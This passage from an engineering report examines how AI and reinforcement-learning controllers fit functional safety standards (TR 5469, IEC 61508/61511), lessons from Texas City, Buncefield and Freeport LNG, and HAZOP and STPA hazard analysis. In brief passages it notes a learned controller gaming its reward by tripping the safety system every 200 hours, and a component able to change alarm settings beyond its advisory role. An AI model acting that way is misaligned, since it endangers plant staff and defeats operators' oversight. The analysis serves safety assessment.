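| A1 | Works in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | A network closes the shutdown valve |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making automatic decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the SIS level sensor |
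| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can decide automatically | A program writes the trip logic |
| B2 | Helps in development, with no automatic decisions | A program searches the requirements for gaps |
| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the SIS has to act |
| D | Stays outside and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model on an isolated computer forecasts solvent purchases |

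The technology class describes how far existing methods can ensure the AI's safety. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional safety standards. In class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. In class III, no known method can satisfy the required properties.

The type of algorithm does not by itself determine the class. TR 5469 would allow class I for a formula that predicts the solvent level from three readings, even if its coefficients were fitted to data, because an engineer can check each coefficient against the physics of the vessel. A deep neural network is more likely to be in class II or III. One product can also contain components of different classes. The code library that multiplies a network's weights is ordinary software, so it can be class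 I even when the network is not.

Combining the two scales gives the following result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C, with training completed beforehand | Existing standards | Existing standards plus further requirements | No adequate methods known in January 2024 |
| D, where learning may continue in service | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

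TR 5469's example of level C is a change in the demand rate on a safety system, which a learned controller on the solvent valve can easily cause. If the controller's policy is in class III, the table's row for levels A1 to C gives no adequate way to assure it. IEC 61511 would allow the same controller as part of the BPCS, with hardly any rules for its software.

TR 5469 cannot override the standard, but an assessor can reasonably use it to ask for more than the standard requires. The operator can then either gather enough evidence about the policy to argue for class II or restrict the controller until level D becomes credible. For level D, the operator would need to separate the hardware and also show that the controller cannot make the SIS act more often than the design assumed, perhaps by limiting the controller's outputs.

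Level C also requires a model's training to finish before the model goes into service. The policies at Yokkaichi and Fadhili learned on simulators, so they meet this condition provided they do not continue learning in the plant.

### From properties to acceptance criteria

For class II, TR 5469 replaces the missing specification with the "three-stage realization principle". The stages of an AI system are acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing new inputs into outputs. For each stage, developers choose the properties they want, break these down into topics, select methods for each topic, and derive acceptance criteria from the methods. An overall argument, for instance in a safety case, then has to connect the criteria to a general standard of acceptable risk, such as "as low as reasonably practicable".

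Suppose a team wants a model to recognise when the solvent vessel is about to lose its liquid seal. For the data, one property might be coverage of dangerous conditions. The team could divide the operating range by gas flow and level, count the records in each part, and require at least 500 in every part that could lead to blow-by. For the training, it might want robustness, and require that a 1 per cent error in any sensor never delays the model's warning by more than 10 seconds. For the processing, it might require an answer within one second on the installed hardware. (These criteria are illustrative.)

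The chain makes each choice visible, so a reviewer can ask why 500 records are enough, but it does not contain the answer. Two competent teams could follow the same steps and arrive at very different criteria, and TR 5469 has no SIL table to show which criteria are right for SIL 2. It does discuss evaluating AI statistically, much as engineers already do for random hardware failures, but describes this as relatively novel.

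Annex A takes the opposite route and goes through the techniques in IEC 61508-3 one by one to see which of them still work. It is meant for class I elements. Most entries are reassuring: functional testing, interface testing, configuration management and failure analysis all apply to AI as well. The exceptions are more informative:

| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Assessment in Annex A |
|---|---|
| Tracing each safety requirement into the software | Works for general code, but sometimes difficult for the trained model |
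| Coding standards | Work for libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Certified tools | Difficult, because developers usually train models with commercial software |
| Formal verification | Possible in part, hardly possible for the whole system |
| Software that keeps no memory of earlier inputs | Not appropriate for AI |
| AI for fault correction | Under review for future editions |

Counting the rows marked "applicable" would therefore give too favourable a picture. The techniques that remain easy to apply mostly examine the surrounding software or test the finished product from the outside, while several of the difficult ones are meant to show why the program behaves as it does. At the solvent vessel, a reviewer could trace "respond within one second" to particular lines of code, but not "close the valve before the seal is lost" to particular weights.

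### Criticism of the classification

André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, criticised both scales while TR 5469 was still a draft. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on safety standards, they object that the usage levels do not reflect the actual risk of the application. A network that prevents a vessel from bursting and one that prevents a small spill are both at level A1.

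The SIL partly addresses this, because it comes from the hazard analysis and would be higher for the vessel. But the classification table does not include the SIL, so it does not show how much more evidence the vessel would need.

The KAN paper's more fundamental objection is that a technology's class depends on whether it can comply with functional safety standards, when TR 5469 exists because those standards do not deal with AI. In its reading, the technology's own features play no part in the classification. The paper favours judging AI by properties such as complexity and transparency, which another chapter of TR 5469 discusses. The published version of TR 5469 calls these factors highly relevant to classification but gives no rule for turning them into a class. A supplier and an assessor could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it belongs in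 class II or class III, and the choice of class would decide whether the project could go ahead.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

The classes will soon matter more because the IEC has written them into the next edition of IEC 61508. The final vote on part 1, which contains the general requirements, closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC's catalogue entry (2026) still listed the part as in development after the vote. In *Standards Development*, the 61508 Association expects the edition in early 2027. That forecast may be out of date, because the same page places an earlier round of voting in early 2026, whereas voting on the draft software part closed in May 2025. The 2010 edition remains current until the new one is published.

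BSI, the British standards body, has a page inviting comments on the draft of IEC 61508 part 1. Under the proposed scope given there, the standard would apply directly to class I software, and to class II software only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft does not extend the standard to class III software, although a note allows the SIL concept to apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The final wording may differ.

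Buyers should watch for that note. A supplier could offer a controller that runs a class III network on SIL 2 hardware. The certificate would be accurate but would cover only the hardware, and a buyer who read "SIL 2" on the data sheet might assume that somebody had also assessed the trained behaviour.

The new edition adds little on how to assure AI. IEC describes the change to part 1 as a clarification of scope with references to outside guidance. In the 2025 draft of the software part, no main clause has a heading about AI. Assuring AI therefore depends almost entirely on TS 22440, a technical specification whose three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for the requirements, describes them as intended for use alongside functional safety standards.

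TS 22440 is not ready. ISO/IEC registered work on the requirements in May 2024 (*Artificial intelligence* project entry), and the comment period on a committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026 (part 3 project entry). That same month, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, called TS 22440 the most promising of the coming standards but wrote that it "cannot be used yet". If the third edition appears first, its rule for class II software will refer developers to an unfinished document.

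Class III leaves a developer with fewer choices. The model can work at level D, where it cannot affect a safety function. Alternatively, TR 5469 allows engineers to analyse what the model has learned, confirm it as engineering knowledge, and then follow the existing standards. For example, a network might find that a certain pressure fluctuation comes shortly before the solvent level collapses. If engineers can explain the fluctuation and confirm it in tests, they can program a conventional trip that responds to it, and the plant does not have to run the network.

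### Should a learned component be inside a SIF?

Markussen and colleagues see little reason at present to use AI in the petroleum industry's safety functions. These functions have fairly simple logic, and in their view the extra complexity of AI is hard to justify. They do not expect AI to be used this way in the near future.

Kurzidem and colleagues are developing a network that stops a factory robot arm when a person comes close, and they point out that machine learning is most useful where an exact specification is impossible. Nobody can write down what a person looks like to a camera in every posture and light. The danger in the solvent vessel is a liquid level, which an engineer can specify with one number and measure with an ordinary sensor. A network would add ways to fail without fixing any problem with the simple trip. The argument against a network is weaker for a camera that detects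 gas leaks or flames, because that task is much closer to the robot's.

Learned components might help in situations that simple trips handle badly. NTNU hopes they could warn early of a drift towards danger, predict how an emergency might escalate, and support remotely operated plants. It argues that some of these functions would need to be part of the safety instrumented system (SIS). Lundteigen also accepts that a trained system might cover more situations than its designers first encountered, but warns that it might behave unexpectedly.

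The advocates have a partial precedent in the move from relays to software. Before the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and many engineers opposed replacing them with programmable controllers. Lundteigen lists their objections: software was less transparent, its faults could stay hidden for years, people could change it too easily, and nobody had agreed on how to develop it. Programmable controllers are now normal in safety systems, and IEC 61508 was part of the industry's answer to those objections. But the industry made software acceptable largely by keeping it simple enough to specify and check, and large trained models are too complex for that.

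Both sides could accept a more limited use. Markussen and colleagues suggest that AI might one day supplement a human operator by activating a safety function that only people activate today. If an operator who has to press a shutdown button misses one event in 10, and a model catches half of the missed events, the two together would miss one in 20. The model would not need a SIL, provided that it could not block the operator's command and that nobody reduced another safeguard because of it.

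TR 5469 would probably place such an addition at level C, which includes AI that clearly reduces risk further and whose failure is not critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The same network would be at level A1 if it replaced the existing trip. Level C would be hard to justify once the plant's risk calculation used the one-in-20 figure.

An addition still has costs. If the model checks the vessel every minute and wrongly orders a shutdown once in a million checks, it causes a needless shutdown about every two years. The operator may also become slower to act after learning that the model usually does. (All the figures for this example are illustrative.)

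### What the lifecycle would have to include

Anyone who does put a learned component inside a SIF needs more than the lifecycle in IEC 61511. In the presentation by Myklebust and colleagues, Lundteigen expected this to happen only "in rare cases" and set out the phases that it would add:

1. Decide which tasks the AI will perform and with how much autonomy.
2. Analyse the hazards that the AI itself introduces.
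3. Write a design requirements specification for the AI's task.
4. Prepare the data.
5. Train the model.
6. Validate and test the trained model.
7. Integrate it into an architecture suited to AI.
8. Monitor the input data for drift.
9. Monitor the performance of the outputs.
10. Decide whether the model needs retraining, and return to training or to another earlier phase if it does.

According to Lundteigen, existing functional safety standards do not cover these phases, although some methods from IEC 61508 may help. The sequence also ends differently from that of a conventional SIF. A conventional trip can run unchanged for years while technicians test the hardware, but plant staff must keep checking whether a learned component's logic is still right.

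Lundteigen leaves open which of the new phases belong in IEC 61508 and which in IEC 61511. Today manufacturers follow IEC 61508 and plants follow IEC 61511, but a model trained on one plant's data does not fit that division well. If the solvent vessel's owners retrain the model after changing the solvent, they are doing development work that IEC 61508 normally leaves to a manufacturer, and few plants employ people qualified to do it.

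## What the incident record shows

Safety cases usually draw on past accidents, which show what can fail and sometimes how often. In 2025, there were almost no such records for learned components in oil and gas. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Elisabeth Lootz, a principal engineer at the Norwegian regulator, said that nobody had developed criteria for reporting AI-related incidents. Companies had reported none to Havtil, and Havtil had seen no systematic reporting inside the companies either. In a conference paper, Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) added that nobody had investigated an AI incident in the industry, in Norway or abroad.

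Other industries have had incidents involving AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, by Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025) of the oil company Equinor, cites reported deaths associated with AI in manufacturing.

### Why an empty record is weak evidence

Some incidents may be missing from the record because nobody recognised them as machine learning failures. Bergh (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*, describes a hypothetical AI system that is supposed to detect a kick during drilling and carry out a series of commands. A kick is an unwanted flow of fluid from the rock into a well, and it can lead to a blowout. The system misreads the situation because its training data contained too few unusual kicks. If this happened, the company would probably file it as a well control incident and might mention the software only as a detail.

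Bad advice from a model is even easier to miss. Most AI in the industry supports human decisions, so when an operator follows a wrong recommendation, the incident report may record only operator error. The plant may not know that a model was involved. Lootz and colleagues found that suppliers do not always tell buyers which digital solution they have bought or when it changes.

Havtil was investigating several serious incidents from 2025, including a spill, well control problems and a fatal lifting accident. Its summary does not mention AI in any of them, but without reporting criteria, this does not rule out that a learned component was in use.

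An empty incident record is weaker evidence of safety when fewer failures are recognised and reported. Suppose learned controllers cause dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per controller-year, n is the total controller-years in service, and p is the chance that somebody recognises and reports a failure. The chance of an empty record is then exp(−λnp). It falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/(np), so an empty record is reasonable evidence only against rates higher than that.

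Suppose, for example, that 100 controller-years pass with no reported failures. If people report every failure, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.03 a year. If they report only one failure in 10, that limit rises to 0.3 a year. In the earlier solvent vessel example, we assumed that ordinary level control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, so with one-in-10 reporting, the empty record could not show that the learned controller is even as good as the loop it replaces. Without reporting criteria, nobody knows what fraction of failures people report.

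Better reporting of small events would help, but only up to a point. Norway has tracked precursors such as gas leaks and well control incidents since 1999, and Lootz and colleagues believe that learning from them has contributed significantly to the industry's improvement. They also warn that precursors provide too little information about rare catastrophes, and that incident reports are a good basis for managing risk mainly where processes are stable and well known. A model retrained every year does not fit that description well.

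Accidents that involved no machine learning offer a different kind of evidence. They show the instrument readings that a learned controller would have received before each accident.

### Texas City, 2005

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance and pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare.

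The level transmitter covered only about 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. Once the liquid had risen past that range, the reading began to fall:

| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

A flooded transmitter of this type responds to the density of the liquid, so its reading fell as the liquid became hotter and lighter. The operator at the control board thought the reading was accurate, because the level normally dropped as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower had no automatic shutdown on high level, so a learned controller there would have had little backup except the relief valves.

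No learned controller ran this tower, so any account of what one would have done is inference and depends heavily on how it was trained. The written procedure called for automatic control of the outlet valve with a target of 50 per cent. A controller pursuing that target would have received a reading of 97 per cent and opened the outlet, and the reading never came close to 50 afterwards. An ordinary PID loop would probably have opened the outlet too, which would have been better than what the operators did, provided the route to storage was open.

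A controller trained to imitate the operators would have learned a more dangerous habit. The operators knew that losing the level could damage the furnace, so they often filled the tower above the transmitter's range and controlled the valve by hand. CSB examined the 19 startups from April 2000 through the fatal one. The level passed the high alarm point 65 times, for more than 50 hours in total, and in 15 startups it went beyond the transmitter's range. Nobody had investigated the 18 earlier startups or considered them abnormal, so their records would have entered the training data as examples of normal operation.

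At 10:10 a.m. the plant's instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving, and CSB concluded that even the outflow reading was probably an instrument error. Comparing the two flows would have revealed that the tower was filling, whatever the level transmitter showed. A trained model that received both flows might have detected the mismatch, but unlike an explicit mass-balance rule, it might also have learned from earlier overfilled startups that this combination was harmless.

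Startups are also a poor source of training data because they are infrequent and can depart from the written procedure. This one stopped overnight and resumed with a different crew, which the procedure did not cover. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found in 15 years of records that incidents were 10 times more likely during startups than in normal operation. A controller's good record in steady running is therefore weak evidence that it is safe to use in a startup.

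### Buncefield, 2005

At the Buncefield fuel depot north of London, the gauge on Tank 912 stuck at 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005 while the tank was filling with petrol. The gauge's three alarms depended on the same reading, so none of them could sound. This account comes from *Buncefield*, published by the Competent Authority, the UK regulators responsible for major accident hazards.

An independent switch was supposed to stop the filling if the level went too high. It failed because there was no padlock holding its test lever in the operating position. The contractor's staff had not fitted one, apparently thinking it was only to prevent tampering. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded shortly after 6:00. More than 40 people were injured, but nobody died. The fire burned for five days.

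A controller that received only the gauge reading could not have distinguished a tank that had stopped filling from a gauge that had stopped working, and no amount of training could have supplied the missing information. If its task was to fill the tank to a target, it would probably have continued filling, though this too is inference. The depot's supervisors had no direct reading of the flow in the pipeline filling Tank 912, and they did not know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion.

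The fault would have been easy to find with the flow as a second input. The tank overflowed two hours and 32 minutes after the gauge stuck. At 550 cubic metres an hour, about 1,400 cubic metres would have entered in that time, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, while the gauge showed no change. Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. This check is also an ordinary rule.

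The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service on 31 August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called the contractor. Nobody recorded any of these failures in the electronic defects log. Data collected that autumn to train a model would have included 14 stuck readings that ended without harm, and engineers who relied on the defects log to clean the data would not have known to remove them.

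The depot's screen displayed a red emergency stop button that was meant to close the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors did not know this. A safety case that relied on operators pressing that button to stop a learned controller would have been wrong. The system's security settings also let all control room staff change any parameter, including the alarm levels. A learned component with the same access rights could have changed them too, even if it was meant only to advise.

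### Freeport LNG, 2022

On 3 June 2022, LNG became trapped in a section of insulated pipe at the Freeport LNG export plant in Texas. The liquid warmed and its pressure rose until the pipe burst on 8 June, releasing about 4.8 tonnes of methane, which exploded. FERC, the US energy regulator that helped oversee the investigation, records no injuries.

The public version of the independent investigators' report, IFO Group's *June 8, 2022* (2022), is heavily redacted. The pipe's only protection against excess pressure was a relief valve, which an operator had most likely left isolated from the pipe after a test on 26 April. The valve should have opened at 225 pounds per square inch (psi), or about 16 bar, but IFO Group calculated a final pressure of 1,313 psi (about 91 bar).

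The line had no pressure instrument, but it had temperature sensors on the inner pipe, and their readings rose throughout the five days. The control room screens displayed these readings faintly and didn't label which pipe they came from. A high reading produced a log entry but no audible or visible warning. Freeport LNG's list of root causes included its failure to adapt the commissioning temperature alarms to warn operators of a warming pipe.

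A learned model that received those temperatures could plausibly have warned of the danger days in advance. As long as a closed pipe contains both boiling liquid and vapour, the temperature determines the pressure, and IFO Group used this relationship to reconstruct most of the pressure history. A soft sensor could have made the same calculation live. A fixed high-temperature alarm would have been simpler, and IFO Group recommended considering one.

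The plant's history would have made the model's task harder. From 21 October to 26 December 2021, the relief valve repeatedly released LNG from the same line and kept the pressure from rising above 225 pounds. A model trained on those two months would have learned that the line could be warm and closed without harm. The relief valve's availability depended on a hand-operated valve whose position probably did not appear in the plant data. The model's input data would presumably have been much the same in both episodes until the pipe passed the temperature at which the relief valve should have opened.

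A learned controller with authority over the valves might also have trapped the LNG, unless someone had written a rule against the combination of valve positions that trapped it. The operating procedures left some valve positions to "operator choice", and the control room operators gave inconsistent answers when investigators asked whether that meant any position was safe. The plant's 2016 hazard study did not cover the combination that trapped the LNG.

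A warning from a model might not have led to action either. Operators complained of excessive alarms, some from equipment that had been out of service for years. More than half of the operations staff had worked over 120 per cent of their scheduled hours in the first half of 2022, and IFO Group considered fatigue a probable contributing factor. A safety case should not assume that overworked staff who already receive too many alarms would act on another one.

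People also noticed signs that were not in the temperature data. On 6 June an operator saw that connected piping had fallen off its supports, and on the morning of the explosion contractors heard banging. An engineer inspected the piping but blamed a missing support, unaware that the temperature was rising. Nobody connected what people had seen and heard outside with the temperature data in the control system.

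### Using these accidents in a safety case

Each of the three plants had records of earlier occasions when its warning sign appeared and no harm followed: overfilling during startup, stuck gauges, and a line that stayed within its pressure limit only because the relief valve kept opening. An assessor can therefore ask how a project team searched its training data for such episodes. Buncefield shows that checking the defects log is not enough. The team would also need to compare readings that should agree, such as the change in level and the difference between inflow and outflow, and examine the periods when they did not.

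The accidents cannot show whether learned controllers would be safer or more dangerous than operators overall. Investigators study disasters, so the record leaves out the many occasions when an operator noticed a bad reading in time and those when automation would have prevented a mistake. It is also easy to imagine a model with the right inputs once the cause is known. The accidents are more useful as demanding cases for a hazard analysis or simulator test than as a source of failure rates.

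### Triton, 2017

In 2017 attackers installed malware, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

The Triton attack matters here because the safety case for a learned controller often relies on the SIS to catch the controller's errors. An intruder who can reach both systems may make them fail together, and a PFD of 0.005 does not measure the chance of that. Triton shows that intruders can tamper with a SIS, though it did not involve a learned controller and does not show how likely such an attack is.

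A learned controller may also add connections to the plant, for example so that a supplier can collect data or install a new model. The safety case should show that none of these connections gives access to the SIS. The security measures belong with the control of changes.

### What an incident report should record

The lack of reporting criteria is partly due to a lack of shared terminology. At a Havtil workshop on using AI to learn from incidents, held on 28 October 2025, participants repeatedly raised the need for a common way to classify causes. They also said that many companies hesitate to share detailed incident data for legal, competitive and security reasons. The workshop produced no specific plans for further work. A common classification could also help with incidents caused by AI if it included a category for learned components.

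A more practical reporting rule would cover every event in which an alarm, the SIS or a relief valve had to act while a learned component was in use. Reporting should not depend on first deciding that the model was to blame, because that is often unclear until an investigation is over. The relief valve openings at Freeport in 2021 show the value of recording events that another layer of protection contained. Companies would also need to report how many hours each component had been in service, because an incident rate cannot be calculated without operating time.

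For each event, the report would need at least five items. The entries below are an illustration for a low-level trip at the solvent vessel:

| Item | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Version 14, installed on 3 March, not retrained since |
| Inputs | Control sensor steady at 12.4 cubic metres for 19 minutes, while the separate SIS sensor fell from 12.4 to 3 |
| Authority | Could move the solvent valve between 0 and 60 per cent |
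| Operator action | None before the trip, then switched to manual control after 40 seconds |
| Other layers | No alarm, SIS closed the shutdown valve, relief valve not needed |

The inputs explain most of this event. The control sensor had stuck just above the alarm point of 12 cubic metres, so the controller received a false reading and the alarm did not sound. Without the row for inputs, a reader of the report might blame either the model or the operator. The record should include the values the model actually received, because a plant's stored data may be averaged or corrected later.

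The version matters because a plant may change the model between an incident and the investigation. At Yokkaichi, for example, Yokogawa modified the controller after its first 35 days. Recording the version may be difficult, since Lootz and colleagues found that suppliers do not always document which versions are in use. Bergh lists up-to-date technical documentation and a log of system events among the requirements for AI in systems important to safety. A buyer can require both in the purchase contract, along with notice of every update before it is installed.

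## Hazard analysis with a learned controller

Engineers must work out what accidents a learned controller could cause before they can decide how much protection it needs. In process plants, they usually start with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which looks for ways the process could go wrong, and then use a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to put rough numbers on the serious ones. Both methods were developed for conventional equipment. In *Skills and expertise required by chemical engineers to adopt new technologies*, Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2024) found little research on whether current hazard tools work for newer technology, and they say the tools are particularly difficult to apply when nobody can see how the technology makes its decisions.

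Take the solvent vessel again, an amine absorber at 70 bar that drains into a drum designed for 10. It normally holds 20 cubic metres of solvent, with the alarm at 12 and the SIS trip at 3. A learned controller now moves the drain valve and sets the speed of the pump that sends fresh solvent to the top. (All figures for the absorber are illustrative.)

### A HAZOP on the absorber

A HAZOP team usually includes process engineers, operators and maintenance staff. The team divides the plant into sections called nodes. For each node, it combines a process parameter, such as flow or level, with a guideword, such as "no", "more", "less" or "other than". Each combination describes a deviation from the way the designers meant the plant to run. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what it would lead to and which safeguards exist.

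The important deviation here is "less level". Kenexis' *HAZOP Worksheets* (2014), from a technical safety consultancy, has such a row for a high-pressure gas separator. The cause is a level loop that fails with its valve too far open, and the consequence is gas blow-by into a low-pressure separator. A worksheet for the absorber would look much the same, with some new causes:

| Deviation | Conventional cause | Cause added by the learned controller | Consequence |
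|---|---|---|---|
| Less level in the absorber | Level sensor sticks high | Policy opens the drain valve too far | Gas blow-by into the drum |
| More level in the absorber | Drain valve sticks shut | Policy holds the valve nearly closed | Solvent leaves with the treated gas |
| Less solvent flow to the absorber | Pump trips | Policy slows the pump to save power | Hydrogen sulphide stays in the gas |
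| More level in the drum | Outlet filter plugs | Policy drains the absorber into a full drum | Solvent reaches the flare |

The last row resembles a real event. Oil & Gas Journal's *Gas conditioning failures show need for design scrutiny* describes an amine plant where a plugged filter restricted the flow out of a low-pressure flash tank. The tank overfilled and amine carried over to the flare. The tank had local gauges but no high-level or high-pressure alarm, so a learned controller there would probably have received no level reading from it.

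The guidewords work well for consequences, because gas at 70 bar does the same damage whatever opened the valve. Primatech, another process safety consultancy, holds that they can generate any conceivable deviation, although teams find the obvious ones much more easily than the rest. The guidewords work less well for causes. If a team lists "level control fails" as a cause for a conventional loop, everyone thinks of a stuck sensor or a seized valve, but for a learned controller the same words also have to cover cases in which nothing has failed.

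### Causes that a HAZOP can miss

Suppose the policy learns to run the absorber at 13 cubic metres instead of 20. The level is still above the alarm and no parameter has left its normal range, so the team has no deviation to record. But if the valve then opens fully and the level falls by 4 cubic metres a minute, the SIS has to act after two and a half minutes instead of four and a quarter. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, describes small changes that each look plausible but together use up the plant's margin. Koelemij was writing about compromised systems, but a badly trained one could do the same. Markussen and colleagues warn that people may not notice such small deviations, a particular problem when the plant already runs close to a limit.

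A HAZOP can miss dangerous combinations of moves, because it normally considers one deviation at a time. Suppose the absorber also has a bypass line around the drain valve, and engineers sized the drum's relief valve only for the gas that can pass through the drain valve. The drum can survive either line opening alone, but if the policy opens both after the liquid has gone, more gas may enter the drum than the relief valve can release. A controller with ten valves has 20 single moves (each valve opening or closing) and 180 pairs of moves. The hazard study at Freeport LNG missed a dangerous combination of valve positions even without a learned controller.

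HAZOP teams already ask how unusual conditions such as foaming solvent affect the process. With a learned controller, they also have to ask whether the training data or the simulator included foam. If not, nobody knows what the controller will do, and Markussen and colleagues point out that a situation absent from training will not necessarily set off an alarm.

Faulty sensors are a familiar hazard too, but a learned controller can depend on more of them. A conventional level loop uses one level sensor, while a policy might use 12 inputs. A bad temperature reading at the top of the absorber could then open the valve at the bottom. If each input can read high, read low, freeze or arrive late, the team has 48 cases to examine instead of four. Bad data can also mislead the operator who is supposed to notice the policy's mistake.

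Guidewords are least suited to finding a badly chosen reward, because they describe departures from the design intent and the reward is part of that intent. The controller in the earlier example, which learned to trip the SIS every 200 hours, did what its reward encouraged. To find the fault, the team needs to see the reward and work out how much of it the policy receives for approaching each dangerous state on the worksheet.

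### Bringing the developer into the HAZOP

Somebody who knows how the model was made needs to answer most of these questions. *The use of AI and machine learning in process plant operation* (2024) summarises a roundtable that the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) held that October. Participants knew of no UK regulatory framework for judging whether an AI system was safe to use in plant control. One promising practice they noted was to apply a HAZOP approach and involve the AI's software developer.

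A developer can tell the team which inputs the policy uses, what range each one covered in training, what behaviour each reward term encourages and what happens if an input goes missing. The developer could also run the policy on its simulator during the meeting, so that if somebody asks what happens when the level reading freezes at 60 per cent, the team can watch the simulated response instead of guessing. However, the simulator may be wrong, and even the developer usually cannot explain why the policy chose a particular action.

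Involving the developer closely in a HAZOP takes up the developer's time, and roundtable participants doubted that it would be easy to repeat at scale. Suppose each HAZOP takes a developer five days of meetings and five of preparation. A supplier with 50 new installations a year would need 500 developer-days, which is more than two people working full-time, and retraining a model could mean reopening its study. A standard information pack would cover the routine questions in less developer time, but it would not help with the follow-up questions that make a HAZOP useful. Participants also said that people who understand both AI and process control are particularly hard to find.

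The team needs to know that the controller is a learned one. Jogia, Alexander and Garnett (2023), in *Ambiguous terminology for advanced control systems can impact the perception of risk*, surveyed chemical and process engineers through LinkedIn. The 24 people who completed the survey agreed little on what "advanced control" means. The sample is tiny, but if a worksheet lists only "advanced control", one reader could take it to mean model predictive control and another a neural network.

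### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, starts from control actions instead of process parameters. It treats an accident as a failure to control the system, which can happen without any component breaking. Analysts first list the losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of every controller, human or automatic, with its commands and feedback. Next they look for unsafe control actions, ask why each might occur, and write requirements to prevent them.

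An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four situations to check for every action. For the absorber's drain valve they might give:

| Situation | Unsafe control action at the absorber |
|---|---|
| Action not provided | Policy does not close the valve as the level falls towards 12 cubic metres |
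| Action provided | Policy opens the valve further when the level is already low |
| Wrong time or order | Policy opens the valve before the solvent pump has restarted |
| Wrong duration | Policy keeps the valve open after a brief high level has passed |

None of these rows depends on a fault or an abnormal reading, so STPA is better suited to finding actions that are plausible but wrong. The diagram also shows which controllers act on the same vessel. At a plant like Fadhili, where several learned agents share a process, analysts could use it to check whether two actions that are safe separately are unsafe together.

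STPA gets harder when analysts ask why an unsafe action might occur. They can suggest reasons for a trained policy's action, such as a bad reward or a gap in the data, but they cannot confirm them by reading the program, as they could with a conventional controller. STPA also produces no frequencies, so analysts still need another method to decide how reliable the SIS has to be.

### Trials of both methods

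The closest trial to a learned controller comes from Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*. They used reinforcement learning to train a simulated drone to deliver packages in a forest, and divided its task into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing. Because they could not analyse the policy's logic, they looked for causes by experiment. They disturbed the simulation and flew each obstacle test 20 times:

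| Wind, metres per second | Flights past a single tree that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

A cluster of three trees cut the success rate to 90 per cent even without wind. Every still-air flight past a single tree succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the 0.25-metre limit set in the analysis, which the success rate alone does not show. Senczyszyn and colleagues then added a penalty for flying too close, but they did not report whether it worked.

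Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the policy was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second if conditions stayed close to those in training. That seems generous for a policy that broke a safety limit in still air and failed one flight in 20 at the top of the range. The method would transfer fairly easily to the absorber. A team could split the operation into startup, steady running, feed changes and shutdown, then add sensor noise, delayed readings and slow valves to the simulator. The researchers acknowledge that such tests can miss rare cases, and that a simulator may not reproduce every real failure.

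*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) adapts HAZOP instead. The researchers found the usual nodes too coarse, since treating a whole model as one node hides how it was developed. Their version has three levels: the system, the steps of building the model (such as collecting and labelling data) and the inside of the model. They also gave some guidewords new meanings. "Less" can mean too little data instead of too little water, and "part of" can mean an incomplete definition or setting. For the absorber, "less" might prompt a team to notice that the training data contain only three startups, and "part of" that the reward leaves out the liquid level.

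They tried this on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find its dock. At the system level, they found that the camera's model might misclassify an object, and at the lower levels they linked low accuracy to causes such as labelling mistakes and missing data. The published example covers only the vision software. For lack of space, it omits the reinforcement learning used to plan the vehicle's movements, which is closer to what a plant controller does.

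Qi and some of the same colleagues later turned to STPA, which their *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls "arguably more effective" than HAZOP for complex systems. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) also chose STPA and used three case studies, including an automated insulin system based on reinforcement learning, to develop guidance for applying it to AI. These studies show that both methods can produce useful questions about learned components, but they do not establish which one finds more hazards, and none examined a process plant. For now it makes sense to keep the HAZOP, which plant staff already know, and add STPA's four questions for every valve and setpoint that the learned controller can change.

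### From hazards to numbers

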